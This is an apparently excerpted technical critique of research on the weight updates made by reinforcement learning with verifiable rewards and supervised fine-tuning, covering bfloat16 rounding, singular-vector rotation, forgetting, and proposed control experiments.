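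Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding amplifies the sparsity, but argue that it can't be the only cause because the training software accumulates updates in 32-bit precision. This argument is inconclusive, because comparing two bfloat16 copies will miss any change smaller than half the spacing between neighbouring numbers, however precisely the software accumulates it.

Zhu and colleagues present two patterns as evidence of an underlying bias in RLVR's updates. RLVR changes small weights more often than chance would predict, and it avoids "principal weights", the entries with the largest absolute values in the sum of the leading terms of W's SVD. Other researchers had found that disturbing these entries badly damages reasoning, so they use them as a stand-in for directions of high curvature, along which the loss rises steeply.

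A random update shows how much of both patterns rounding could produce. Suppose the weights follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and each receives an independent normal change with standard deviation τ. If a change is visible when it exceeds a fraction c of the weight (about 0.3% in bfloat16), the share of weights that visibly change is

p = 1 − (2/π) arctan(cs/τ)

Matching p to the measured share determines τ, which then determines the predicted overlap with small weights. The table compares this prediction with the results of Shen and colleagues.

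| Training | Weights visibly changed | Share of those among the smallest 30%, measured | Same share for a random update |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.7% | 31.9% | about 32% |
| On-policy distillation | 46.3% | 53.6% | about 54% |
| RLVR | 27.8% | 73.5% | about 75% |

The random update is not concentrated on small weights, yet it reproduces all three results to within about two percentage points. Rounding therefore seems to explain the first pattern.

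Rounding can also account for most of the second pattern, because principal weights tend to be large. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, marked 10% of each matrix as principal. These entries received 5.3% of the visible changes in one RLVR model, and 8.5% and 8.8% in two SFT models with the same starting point. If the leading tenth of singular directions holds about a third of W's squared norm, as in a random square matrix, a random update would put about 5% of the visible changes in these entries for RLVR and 8% for SFT. Zhu and colleagues also found that the avoidance of principal weights became stronger when they excluded those that were small in the original matrix. Rounding would have this effect too, since the remaining principal weights are large.

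An update can also avoid the principal weights and still change the leading singular directions. The term σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ is usually nonzero in almost every entry of the matrix, so an update can change this term a lot without changing its largest entries.

Different RLVR runs change many of the same weights, but independent random updates would overlap almost as much. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same checkpoint with different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that both changed by the number that at least one changed. For the query matrix in layer 13, this ratio averaged 0.58, against 0.43 for independent sets of the same size. Two independent random updates would give a ratio of about 0.55, because both would visibly change the smaller weights. The runs' changes also formed shared stripes along the rows of W_Q, W_K and W_V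 and the columns of W_O, which means that some coordinates inside the attention heads changed more than others. Independent random changes would produce these stripes only if the weights in those rows and columns were unusually small.

### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues explain their results with three "gates" that every update passes through. The first limits how far one step can change the model's answers, the second steers that step, and the third is rounding.

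The first gate concerns the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The proof considers an idealised step that reweights the model's answers by exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β is a constant, and then fits the network to the result as closely as possible. For a small step, the new model's divergence from the old one is at most about that of the reweighted target. If this divergence is at most K, the parameter change Δθ satisfies

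‖Δθ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

up to a small correction. Here μ is a lower bound on the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's probabilities respond to the parameters in the directions the update uses.

This derivation assumes that a real training step behaves like the idealised fit and that μ isn't close to zero, but the paper doesn't measure μ. The bound covers only one step, and in a run without an explicit KL penalty, the divergence from the starting model kept rising. The conclusion also isn't specific to reinforcement learning. The divergence grows with the square of the step size for any small step, so an SFT step of the same length could satisfy the same bound.

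The second gate is the part of the theory that most needs support. Zhu and colleagues conclude from Wedin's and Weyl's inequalities that updates favour directions of low curvature, but those bounds depend only on an update's size, not its direction.

A limit on KL divergence allows longer steps where the curvature is low. A direction with one hundredth of the curvature permits a step ten times as long. But the gradient and the optimiser determine the step's direction, which the theory doesn't derive. Zhu and colleagues say that measuring curvature directly would take too much computation for long reasoning answers. The evidence for this gate therefore comes mostly from principal weights, where rounding produces a similar pattern.

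The argument for the third gate is sound, but the gate's effect depends on the training setup. Software that keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights can accumulate tiny steps until they are large enough to change the bfloat16 weights, while software that updates bfloat16 weights directly loses many of those steps. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that updating bfloat16 weights directly requires a higher learning rate to compensate.

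The paper's additional tests raise a further problem for the first gate. Zhu and colleagues found the same small rotations in two models trained with DPO and SimPO, which learn from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. The proof requires new answers to be sampled from the current model at each step, which these methods don't do. A low learning rate would explain the small rotations in all these models, wherever the answers came from.

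### Rotating a layer without changing its function

In one experiment in *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues tried to show that the pretrained weights cause the pattern. They used the freedom inside an attention head described earlier, replacing W_V with RW_V and W_O with W_ORᵀ in two layers of Qwen3-4B, where R is an orthogonal matrix. This leaves the model's outputs unchanged. In one of the two layers they also reordered the heads. They then trained the altered model with reinforcement learning and compared which entries changed with those that changed in a run on the original model.

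The overlap fell to chance level in both altered layers, but in the untouched layers it stayed about as high as between two ordinary runs. Zhu and colleagues call this strong causal evidence that the bias comes from pretrained geometry.

The experiment tests the choice of coordinates more than geometry. Suppose ordinary training adds an update that writes only to the first of two head coordinates. If R rotates those coordinates by 45 degrees, the equivalent update in the altered model writes to both, at 0.71 times the strength in each. This update has the same effect on the model but occupies different entries of the matrix, so the overlap would fall even if both runs learned the same thing.

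Reordering the heads makes this especially clear. Adam updates each weight separately, so moving a head's weights to another position moves their updates with them. Comparing the original and reordered weights position by position then compares different heads.

The rotation also preserves most of the geometry used in the rest of the paper, because it turns only the singular vectors inside the head. If the singular structure guides training, the altered run should make the same update in rotated coordinates. Zhu and colleagues could check this by multiplying the trained W_V by Rᵀ and comparing the two updates. A match would support their account. If the updates still differed more than those from two ordinary runs, the preference would depend on the coordinates in which Adam works.

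The result fits the rounding explanation. Two ordinary runs overlap partly because the same entries are small in both, and a rotation changes which entries are small.

### Smaller updates and smaller angles

A smaller update generally turns singular vectors less, so a fair comparison of training methods has to account for update size. The models in *The Path Not Taken* differ in update size and in several other ways. The Qwen3-8B pair has different starting points, since RLVR began where SFT ended. DeepSeek's distillation moved its 1.5B model by 11.9% of the weights' norm, according to Yu and colleagues, while the long reinforcement learning run that followed moved it by about 0.3%. The Qwen3-14B pair is the only one matched on mathematics performance, but it wasn't matched on update size. SFT visibly changed 81% of the weights and reinforcement learning 32%.

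The comparison by Shen and colleagues has the same weakness. Their SFT run used a learning rate that started ten times higher than the RLVR run's, lasted about five times as many steps, and used different data. Its singular values moved about 100 times as much, which suggests that the whole update was dozens of times larger, so a ratio of 20 or more between the angles is unsurprising.

The best available evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who list update sizes for several models trained from the same 1.5B checkpoint. DeepScaleR and JustRL are public models trained from that checkpoint with RLVR. Yu and colleagues used each as a teacher twice, once for SFT on its answers and once for on-policy distillation.

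| Training | Update size, relative to the weights | Relative change in singular values | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on DeepScaleR's answers | 0.83% | 0.018% | 0.02 |
| RLVR, DeepScaleR | 0.07% | 0.002% | 0.03 |
| Distillation from DeepScaleR | 0.05% | 0.001% | 0.03 |
| SFT on JustRL's answers | 0.72% | 0.014% | 0.02 |
| RLVR, JustRL | 0.50% | 0.204% | 0.41 |
| Distillation from JustRL | 0.12% | 0.004% | 0.03 |

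DeepScaleR's singular values changed about nine times less than those of the matching SFT model, but its whole update was eleven times smaller. Relative to the distance moved, five of the six runs changed the singular values at about the same rate, which is close to what a random update would give for matrices of these sizes. (The last column is approximate, because the update size covers the whole model and the change in singular values is a median over matrices.)

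JustRL is the exception. Its update was nearly as large as the SFT updates, but it changed the singular values more than ten times as much as they did, and it changed principal weights almost as often, at 8.4%. Yu and colleagues call this checkpoint atypical. It shows that reinforcement learning can change the spectrum more than SFT, but one model isn't enough to establish what large RLVR updates usually do.

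None of these studies compares angles at equal update size, though the existing checkpoints would allow it. Researchers could scale an SFT update to the same norm as the RLVR update, add it to the original weights, and measure the angles again. The comparison also needs a random update with the same singular values as the RLVR update, added and measured in the same way. If the RLVR angles were still smaller than both, that would be evidence that RLVR steers updates away from the leading directions. I expect most of the gap to disappear, though a smaller difference could remain.

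The objective could still affect the size of the update. Shen and colleagues started distillation and RLVR from the same model, with the same prompts and learning rate. Distillation moved the weights further in about 300 steps than RLVR did in about 1,000. A teacher's feedback on every token probably produces more consistent gradients than one reward per answer.

Whether the model writes its own answers seems to matter less. When Shen and colleagues kept the distillation objective but trained on answers written by the teacher, the update was somewhat larger and its stable rank hardly changed. Mixing in a large share of the RLVR objective, however, changed how the stable rank developed.

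Yu and colleagues also tested whether a few directions of the update produce its effect. They kept the leading 1% of each update's singular terms and scaled them up to the norm of the full update. On the mathematics competition AIME 2024, the distilled model scored 41.5% with this edited update, compared with 39.4% with the full update and 29.2% before training. The SFT model's score fell to 1.7%, but this may be only because its edited update was too strong. The full SFT update was already 17 times larger, and its leading terms held less of its energy, so they had to be scaled up more.

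### Training only some of the weights

If RLVR must avoid principal weights, training only those weights should work badly. Zhu and colleagues tested this on the 1.5B model by choosing sets of weights before training and freezing the rest. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Weights trained | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
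| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| All except principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Small or not principal | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only principal weights gave the worst result both times, about 1.5 points below training the other half. This is more direct evidence than the overlaps, but the difference is small, and the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much of it is noise. Rounding could also contribute, because the model computes its answers with bfloat16 copies of the weights, so changes to large weights take longer to have any effect.

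Zhu and colleagues also tested PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts the adapter from the original matrix's leading singular terms. It did no better than ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at higher learning rates. They attribute this to forcing updates into the leading directions. But PiSSA's two thin matrices both start with large entries, while one of LoRA's starts at zero. The same learning rate can therefore change the full weight matrix more, which might be enough to cause the collapse.

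### Following the overlap step by step

An average over a whole run can hide short periods when updates behave differently. Yang and colleagues therefore measured each update separately in *GCPO*, using the chance-corrected overlap described earlier.

Before this correction, the average overlap was 6.2% in Qwen3-8B and 2.3% in GLM4-9B. Yang and colleagues consider these low values consistent with earlier work on updates that avoid the leading directions, including that of Shen, Yu and their colleagues. But both averages are well above the chance level for k = 8, the value Yang and colleagues used for training. If they also used k = 8 here, the updates favoured the leading directions.

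The overlap also rose sharply at times, and sustained or repeated rises often came before a fall in validation accuracy. Yang and colleagues describe this link as correlational, and it is based on a handful of displayed runs, smoothed over five steps. The runs used GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, at ten times the learning rate used for the other full-parameter methods in the study. On GLM4-9B, GRPO reduced mathematics accuracy from 66.5% to 59.4%. The sharp rises may therefore be a symptom of training that was already too aggressive, and it would be useful to know whether they still precede a fall in accuracy at the lower rate.

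To test for a causal effect, Yang and colleagues edited a GRPO update from step 150 of training Qwen3-8B to use software tools. They scaled the part of the update that overlapped with the top-k subspaces up or down while keeping each layer's update norm fixed. The original update scored 56.9%. Removing the overlapping part raised accuracy, and enlarging it steadily lowered accuracy. Adding energy in the top-k subspaces reduced accuracy much more than adding it in random ones. The trend repeated in three other settings.

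This is good evidence that an edit's direction matters at a fixed norm, but the effect may only reflect how much a layer's inputs lie along each direction. If ordinary inputs lie mostly along W's leading input directions, an edit along those directions changes the layer's output much more than an equally large edit elsewhere. A better control would match the edits by how much they change the outputs on real text.

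GCPO, the training method built on these findings, uses a low-rank adapter and removes any part of its update that reads from the top eight input directions or writes to the top eight output directions. The table shows results for GLM4-9B on mathematics.

| Where the adapter's update may lie | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Anywhere (ordinary LoRA) | 72.3% |
| Outside the top output directions only | 73.5% |
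| Outside the top input directions only | 73.6% |
| Outside both (GCPO) | 74.6% |
| Inside a random subspace | 66.5% |
| Inside the top subspaces | 62.6% |

Confining the update to the leading subspaces appears to hurt performance badly, but this may be partly because it leaves very little to train. With k = 8 on both sides, each matrix would have only 64 adjustable numbers. The random subspace is therefore the better comparison if it has the same dimension. It scored almost exactly the same as the untrained model (66.5%), and the leading subspaces scored 3.9 points lower.

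The test set has only 50 problems, so 3.9 points is about two problems and GCPO's advantage over ordinary LoRA is about one. Yang and colleagues repeated their main comparison with three training seeds and found little variation, but every run used the same 50 problems. The code and tool-use tests were also small, with 17 and 68 items. GCPO had the highest average in all six combinations of model and task, which is more persuasive than any single score.

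## Whether rotation causes forgetting

Some researchers think that rotating a model's leading singular vectors damages its existing abilities. If they are right, developers could protect a model by limiting how far those vectors rotate. The main evidence comes from Jin and colleagues, who found that language models lost accuracy on a variant of a card game during supervised fine-tuning and regained much of it during reinforcement learning, while the singular values barely changed.

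### A card game with an altered rule

In the card game GeneralPoints, the model sees four cards and has to write a formula that uses each card once and equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. To test generalisation, the researchers count them as 11, 12 and 13. For the cards 1, 3, K and 6, a correct answer is 10 × 3 − 6 ÷ 1 under the training rule and 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3 under the altered rule.

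Jin and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B with SFT and then with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows accuracy under the altered rule, with the number of correct answers out of 234 in brackets. The figures come from an earlier draft of their paper.

| Model | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
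| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.5% (41) | 9.0% (21) | 15.4% (36) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.7% (46) | 17.1% (40) | 19.7% (46) |

Llama peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 and Qwen at checkpoint 120 of 800. After these peaks, accuracy under the training rule kept rising and loss on held-out problems kept falling, so ordinary early stopping would have missed the best checkpoint.

Llama's decline is too large to be noise. Qwen's is only six problems, about one standard error (2.5 percentage points) for a score near 17% on 234 problems. The best checkpoint's score is also partly luck, because the researchers picked that checkpoint by its score on this test. Llama scored 17.5% at checkpoint 140 but 15.0% at checkpoint 150, and averaged 16.0% from checkpoint 100 to 150. This weakens the claim that reinforcement learning only restores what SFT lost and never surpasses it, since Llama's 15.4% is within two problems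 of that average.

"Forgetting" is also a loose description of the decline. At checkpoint 10, Llama solved no problems under the altered rule, mostly because it hadn't learned the answer format. So SFT had brought out the ability that Llama later lost. Longer training on the rule that a king counts as 10 may simply have made that habit harder to override.

Five general benchmarks come closer to measuring forgetting in the usual sense. Between the best checkpoint and the end of SFT, Llama fell from 81% to 62% on commonsense questions and from 46% to 36% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Reinforcement learning raised these scores to 69% and 37%. Qwen lost less, and its instruction following improved at both stages. All the scores are whole percentages, which suggests that each benchmark had about 100 questions.

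Reinforcement learning helped Llama only when it started between SFT checkpoints 420 and 1,200. Jin and colleagues suggest that PPO needs a mix of right and wrong answers, and in this range the model solved roughly 40–80% of problems under the training rule. They also suggest that PPO helps because many hands have several correct formulas. SFT lowers the probability of every formula except the one in the training data, while PPO rewards any correct formula. This explanation is plausible and doesn't involve singular vectors.

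### Restoring the old values or the old vectors

To find out which part of the decomposition carried the change, Jin and colleagues edited the query, key, value and feed-forward matrices. Let "old" mean the best SFT checkpoint and "new" the end of SFT. One edit restored the old singular values and the other restored the old singular vectors:

U_new Σ_old V_newᵀ  and  U_old Σ_new V_oldᵀ

Restoring the singular values had a negligible effect under either rule, while restoring the singular vectors had much larger effects. In Llama, restoring the vectors reduced accuracy under the training rule and recovered accuracy under the altered rule. Qwen's accuracy under the altered rule changed little. The vectors also mattered more when the same edits were made to the model after reinforcement learning, using the values or vectors from the end of SFT. The researchers concluded that rotation is the key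 mechanism behind both the forgetting and the recovery.

A short calculation shows why this conclusion doesn't follow. Subtract the old matrix from the version with restored vectors:

U_old Σ_new V_oldᵀ − U_old Σ_old V_oldᵀ = U_old (Σ_new − Σ_old) V_oldᵀ

Multiplying by matrices with orthonormal columns doesn't change the Frobenius norm, so

‖U_old Σ_new V_oldᵀ − W_old‖_F = ‖Σ_new − Σ_old‖_F

The matrix with restored vectors therefore differs from the old matrix by exactly the change in singular values. By the same argument, the matrix with restored values differs from the new matrix by that amount, as the *ISO* study also proved.

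Jin and colleagues found tiny changes in the singular values but don't compare them with the size of the update. If the ratio of the two was 1.6%, as expected for a small random update to a 4,096-wide matrix, restoring the vectors would undo more than 98% of the distance that training had moved the matrix, and restoring the values would undo almost none of it. That would explain why restoring the vectors changes the model's behaviour and restoring the values doesn't.

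Likewise, restoring the singular vectors removes the earlier backdoor in diag(20, 5, 0.1), but restoring the singular values does not, because the backdoor changes them by only 0.006 in total. The same would hold whether the update had taught the model something useful or nothing at all.

So the claim that rotation, rather than the singular values, causes forgetting just means that the update causes forgetting. The experiment can't separate rotation from any other description of the update, such as its size or the inputs it affects. Shrinking intruder dimensions raised a similar problem, because it also moved the weights back towards their original values.

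In the draft, Jin and colleagues describe a further test as causal proof. They put the singular vectors from the end of SFT back into the models after reinforcement learning. Accuracy under the altered rule fell from 16.2% to 10.6% for Llama and from 19.8% to 19.0% for Qwen. If the singular values barely changed, this edit nearly reverses reinforcement learning in the edited matrices, so accuracy should return to roughly its level at the end of SFT, which was 9.0% for Llama and 17.1% for Qwen. Both results are within about five problems of this prediction. The unedited matrices or noise could explain the difference.

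The identity also helps resolve a discrepancy between the two papers. Jin and colleagues wrote in the draft that the restored vectors came from the original pretrained model. Restoring all of them would then have nearly recreated that model, which was unlikely to produce the required answer format. The later description, that they came from the best SFT checkpoint, fits the reported recovery much better.

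### Restoring some layers or some ranks

Partial restoration might be more informative, because it doesn't return the whole model to an earlier state. Jin and colleagues restored the vectors in the first 5 layers, then the first 10, and so on. In Llama, accuracy under the altered rule recovered when they restored the first 10 layers and the last 5. Accuracy under the training rule had dropped substantially by the time they restored 30 layers in Llama or 15 in Qwen.

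These results give some evidence of where the important changes are. But restoring every vector in a layer makes its edited matrices nearly identical to the old ones, so copying the old matrices would have given almost the same result. The effect of restoring the last five layers also depends on having already restored all the others.

Restoring by rank is different. If the first k pairs of vectors are old and the others new, the edited matrix is

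M_k = Σ_{i≤k} σᵢ′uᵢvᵢᵀ + Σ_{i>k} σᵢ′uᵢ′vᵢ′ᵀ

where a prime marks the new values and vectors. The old vectors are perpendicular to each other, and so are the new ones, but an old vector generally isn't perpendicular to a new one. The numbers σᵢ′ are therefore no longer the singular values of M_k, and M_k may not lie between the old matrix and the new one.

The "mix" update shows how large this error can be. It changes diag(1.01, 1.00) by only 0.014 in Frobenius norm but rotates the singular vectors by 31.7 degrees. Restoring only the first pair gives the matrix with rows (1.29, −0.44) and (−0.44, 0.72), whose singular values are 1.53 and 0.48. This matrix is about 0.75 from both the old and new matrices, more than 50 times the size of the update. Restoring the second pair too brings the matrix within 0.009 of the old one.

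In a large matrix, the extra error comes mainly from pairs of directions with one on each side of the cut at k. For a small random update to a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a first-order estimate puts this error at roughly the size of the whole update when k is near the middle. The error disappears only when k is zero or equals the total number of singular vectors.

This complicates the finding that Llama's accuracy under the altered rule recovered both when the researchers restored the top 768 vectors and when they restored the last 1,024. They infer that generalisation depends on both ends of the spectrum. But restoring the last vectors also removes the mismatch between old and new ones, so some of the recovery at that end could come from repairing damage the partial edit caused. The draft's most practical result is that restoring the top 20% of vectors or the first 25% of layers recovers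 70–80% of performance. The same caution applies to the result for vectors.

A better edit would write the update ΔW in the old singular basis and delete chosen entries eᵢⱼ, such as those that connect the top-k directions to the rest. In that basis, every entry of the edited matrix then has either its old value or its new one, so no mismatch arises. Repeating the edit with randomly chosen entries of equal total energy would show whether it matters which entries are deleted.

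### How far the vectors turned

The direct measurements of rotation are inconsistent. In an appendix on principal angles, Jin and colleagues say that they kept all the singular vectors, but they report angles that rise from 25–30 degrees to 90. On the matrix's smaller side, the full set of singular vectors always spans the whole space, so the angles must be zero. On the larger side, such angles would require an enormous update.

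The reported rotation of 0.88 degrees at k = 384 is much easier to reconcile with a learning rate of one millionth. A rotation of under one degree can still matter, as the backdoor example shows, but it doesn't fit the idea that the model's main directions have been thoroughly rearranged.

### Protecting the leading block during SFT

If rotation of the leading vectors causes forgetting, limiting it during SFT should prevent some of the loss. Jin and colleagues tried penalising the rotation of the top-ranked vectors and reported promising results. Members of the same team developed the idea into *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*, from May 2026, which the ICML version describes as a practical way to retain pretrained structure. The method adds a penalty to the SFT loss for each chosen matrix:

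λ‖U_kᵀ ΔW V_k‖_F²

U_k and V_k hold the original top k singular vectors. The penalty is λ times the sum of eᵢⱼ² over the first k rows and columns, and by default k = 768 and λ = 1.

The researchers justify protecting this block by approximating how an update Δw changes the loss l on an ability the model should keep:

l(w + Δw) ≈ l(w) + ∇l(w)·Δw + ½ Δwᵀ H Δw

H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes the loss's curvature. If the original model is near a minimum of the loss for this ability, the gradient term is close to zero and most of the damage comes from the curvature term. An update should then avoid directions in which the loss curves steeply.

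Computing H for a large model is impractical, so they use the empirical Fisher information, which sums the products gₜgₜᵀ of the gradients from individual examples. This too is expensive to store, but its overlap with a block is easy to measure. For the gradient matrices Gₜ, the share inside the top r × r block is

Σₜ‖U_rᵀGₜV_r‖_F² / Σₜ‖Gₜ‖_F²

In all three models tested, a block with about 5% of the entries in an early attention layer's query matrix held about 20% of the gradient energy, four times the share expected by chance. The leading directions are therefore more sensitive than average. But about 80% of the energy lies outside the block, and one matrix per model is weak evidence for a rule about the whole network.

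They also prove that increasing k beyond some point q can't help. The proof assumes that changes outside the top-q block don't damage the abilities one wants to keep, which is most of what they need to show to justify the method.

### Results on three models

The researchers trained three instruction-tuned models on about 25,000 mathematics examples. They then tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks and six others, which covered science, general knowledge, instruction following, safety and truthfulness. The table gives average accuracy over several attempts per question.

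| Model | Mathematics: original / SFT / protected | Other benchmarks: original / SFT / protected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 / 25.7 / 26.0 | 41.6 / 43.3 / 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5 / 37.8 / 39.2 | 54.1 / 52.7 / 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.7 / 25.7 / 26.9 | 47.3 / 41.1 / 42.8 |

Ordinary SFT improved Llama's average on the other benchmarks, so there was no average loss for protection to prevent. Protection added 0.1 points overall, with gains on three of the six benchmarks and losses on the other three. In the 7B Qwen model, it prevented about half of a small loss. The 3B model showed the clearest forgetting, with a loss of 6.2 points. Protection improved its scores on all six benchmarks but prevented only about a quarter of that loss.

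Dynamic Fine-Tuning, another method, rescales the training signal by each token's probability. It retained slightly more performance on the other benchmarks for both Qwen models, but it learned less mathematics and ended below the original models. The argument for the penalty is therefore that it improves the trade-off between learning and retention, with a modest 6% increase in GPU time.

These gains are small enough that the evaluation method matters. When the researchers tested Llama with one attempt per question instead of four, protection appeared to add 3.6 points on the other benchmarks, compared with 0.1 points with four attempts. In the single-attempt results, every MMLU-Pro score is a multiple of 1/70, so that benchmark probably had only 70 questions. The paper does not report how results vary between training seeds.

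The advantage lasted through 100 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. Protected models finished 0.4 to 2.3 points ahead of ordinary SFT models in mathematics and 1.1 to 1.4 ahead on the other benchmarks. For the 7B Qwen model, ordinary SFT lowered the score on the other benchmarks from 54.1 to 52.7, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 55.2, above the original level.

### What the penalty restrains

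Despite its name, the method doesn't target rotation specifically. With k = 1, the penalty is λe₁₁², where e₁₁ is the first-order change in the largest singular value, σ₁. This version would penalize changes in σ₁ but let u₁ and v₁ rotate freely.

With larger k, the penalty also covers mixing among the top k singular vectors, but to first order it still doesn't limit how far their subspaces turn. That depends on the entries that connect a direction inside the top k to one outside, which the penalty doesn't cover. For example, an update that maps v₁ to an output direction outside the top k turns u₁ without being penalised. The method does penalise multiplying W by 1.01, which turns no singular vector.

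The researchers do report smaller rotations in all three models, but they measured subspaces of the first k left singular vectors only up to k = 512, and the protected block has 768. The penalty directly limits mixing between the first 512 vectors and the next 256. Since those 256 have the singular values closest to those of the first 512, this mixing probably accounts for much of the angle at k = 512. Measuring at k = 768 and above would show whether the method also reduces the rotation that it doesn't penalise.

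They also found that the protected models' hidden states stayed closer to those of the original model. Any penalty that makes the update smaller could have the same effect.

### Comparison with keeping all the weights close

For a square matrix, protecting every singular vector amounts to ordinary weight anchoring, which discourages all changes equally. The researchers compared several values of k on two models and used one attempt per question on the other benchmarks.

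| Protected directions | Llama, mathematics | Llama, others | Qwen 7B, mathematics | Qwen 7B, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary SFT) | 25.7 | 41.6 | 37.8 | 51.1 |
| 256 | 26.0 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 52.9 |
| 768 | 26.0 | 45.2 | 39.2 | 53.2 |
| 2,048 | 24.0 | 43.0 | 38.4 | 54.6 |
| All (weight anchoring) | 18.2 | 41.1 | 37.1 | 55.2 |
| Original model | 17.6 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 55.3 |

An intermediate k looks best for Llama. For Qwen, accuracy on the other benchmarks rises with k until it matches the original model's, which we would expect if a tighter constraint just left less room for change.

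The comparison doesn't show that singular directions are the right ones to protect. The researchers appear to have kept λ = 1 throughout, and in a 4,096-wide matrix, anchoring every weight applies that penalty to 28 times as many entries as k = 768 does. Llama barely learned with every weight anchored, so its mathematics score stayed within a point of the original model's. A fair test would tune λ for weight anchoring until the anchored model matched the protected model's mathematics accuracy, and then compare the two on the other benchmarks.

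The paper's own theory gives no reason to skip this test. Where the gradient of the full loss is zero, the penalty's gradient balances that of the task loss f, which gives

‖U_kᵀ ΔW V_k‖_F ≤ ‖∇f‖_F / (2λ)

The bound holds for any orthonormal U_k and V_k, including random ones. An obvious control is therefore to penalize a random block of the same size, adjusting λ so that the update has the same norm.

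### An experiment that would isolate rotation

To test rotation itself, one needs updates of equal size that differ only in how far they turn the leading subspaces. The perturbation formulas suggest a simple way to build them. Choose a cut at k, and pair each of several directions just above it with one just below. For each pair i and j, set

eᵢⱼ = ε and eⱼᵢ = ε

in the first update, and

eᵢⱼ = ε and eⱼᵢ = −ε

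in the second, with every other entry zero.

The two updates have the same singular values, and therefore the same rank and norms. For any input x, both change the output along uᵢ by ε(vⱼ·x) and along uⱼ by ε(vᵢ·x), apart from a sign, so the total change has the same length. But the first rotates the singular vectors by about ε/(σᵢ − σⱼ) and the second by about ε/(σᵢ + σⱼ). With singular values of 1.01 and 1.00 and ε = 0.001, the angles are 5.7 and 0.03 degrees.

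Researchers could add both kinds of update to many layers of a model, repeat this with random signs for each pair, and measure how much accuracy drops on general benchmarks. If large angles cause forgetting, the first kind should reduce accuracy far more than the second. Linear algebra gives no reason to expect this difference, since both kinds change each layer's output by the same amount for the same input.

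A second experiment would test the idea during real training. Separate runs could penalise the top-k block, the entries that connect that block to the rest of the matrix, an equal number of random entries, or all entries equally. Each penalty would be tuned to give the same update norm and, as closely as possible, the same accuracy on the new task. The penalty on the connecting entries most directly limits how far the leading subspaces rotate. If that run showed the least forgetting, there would be much better evidence that rotation causes it.
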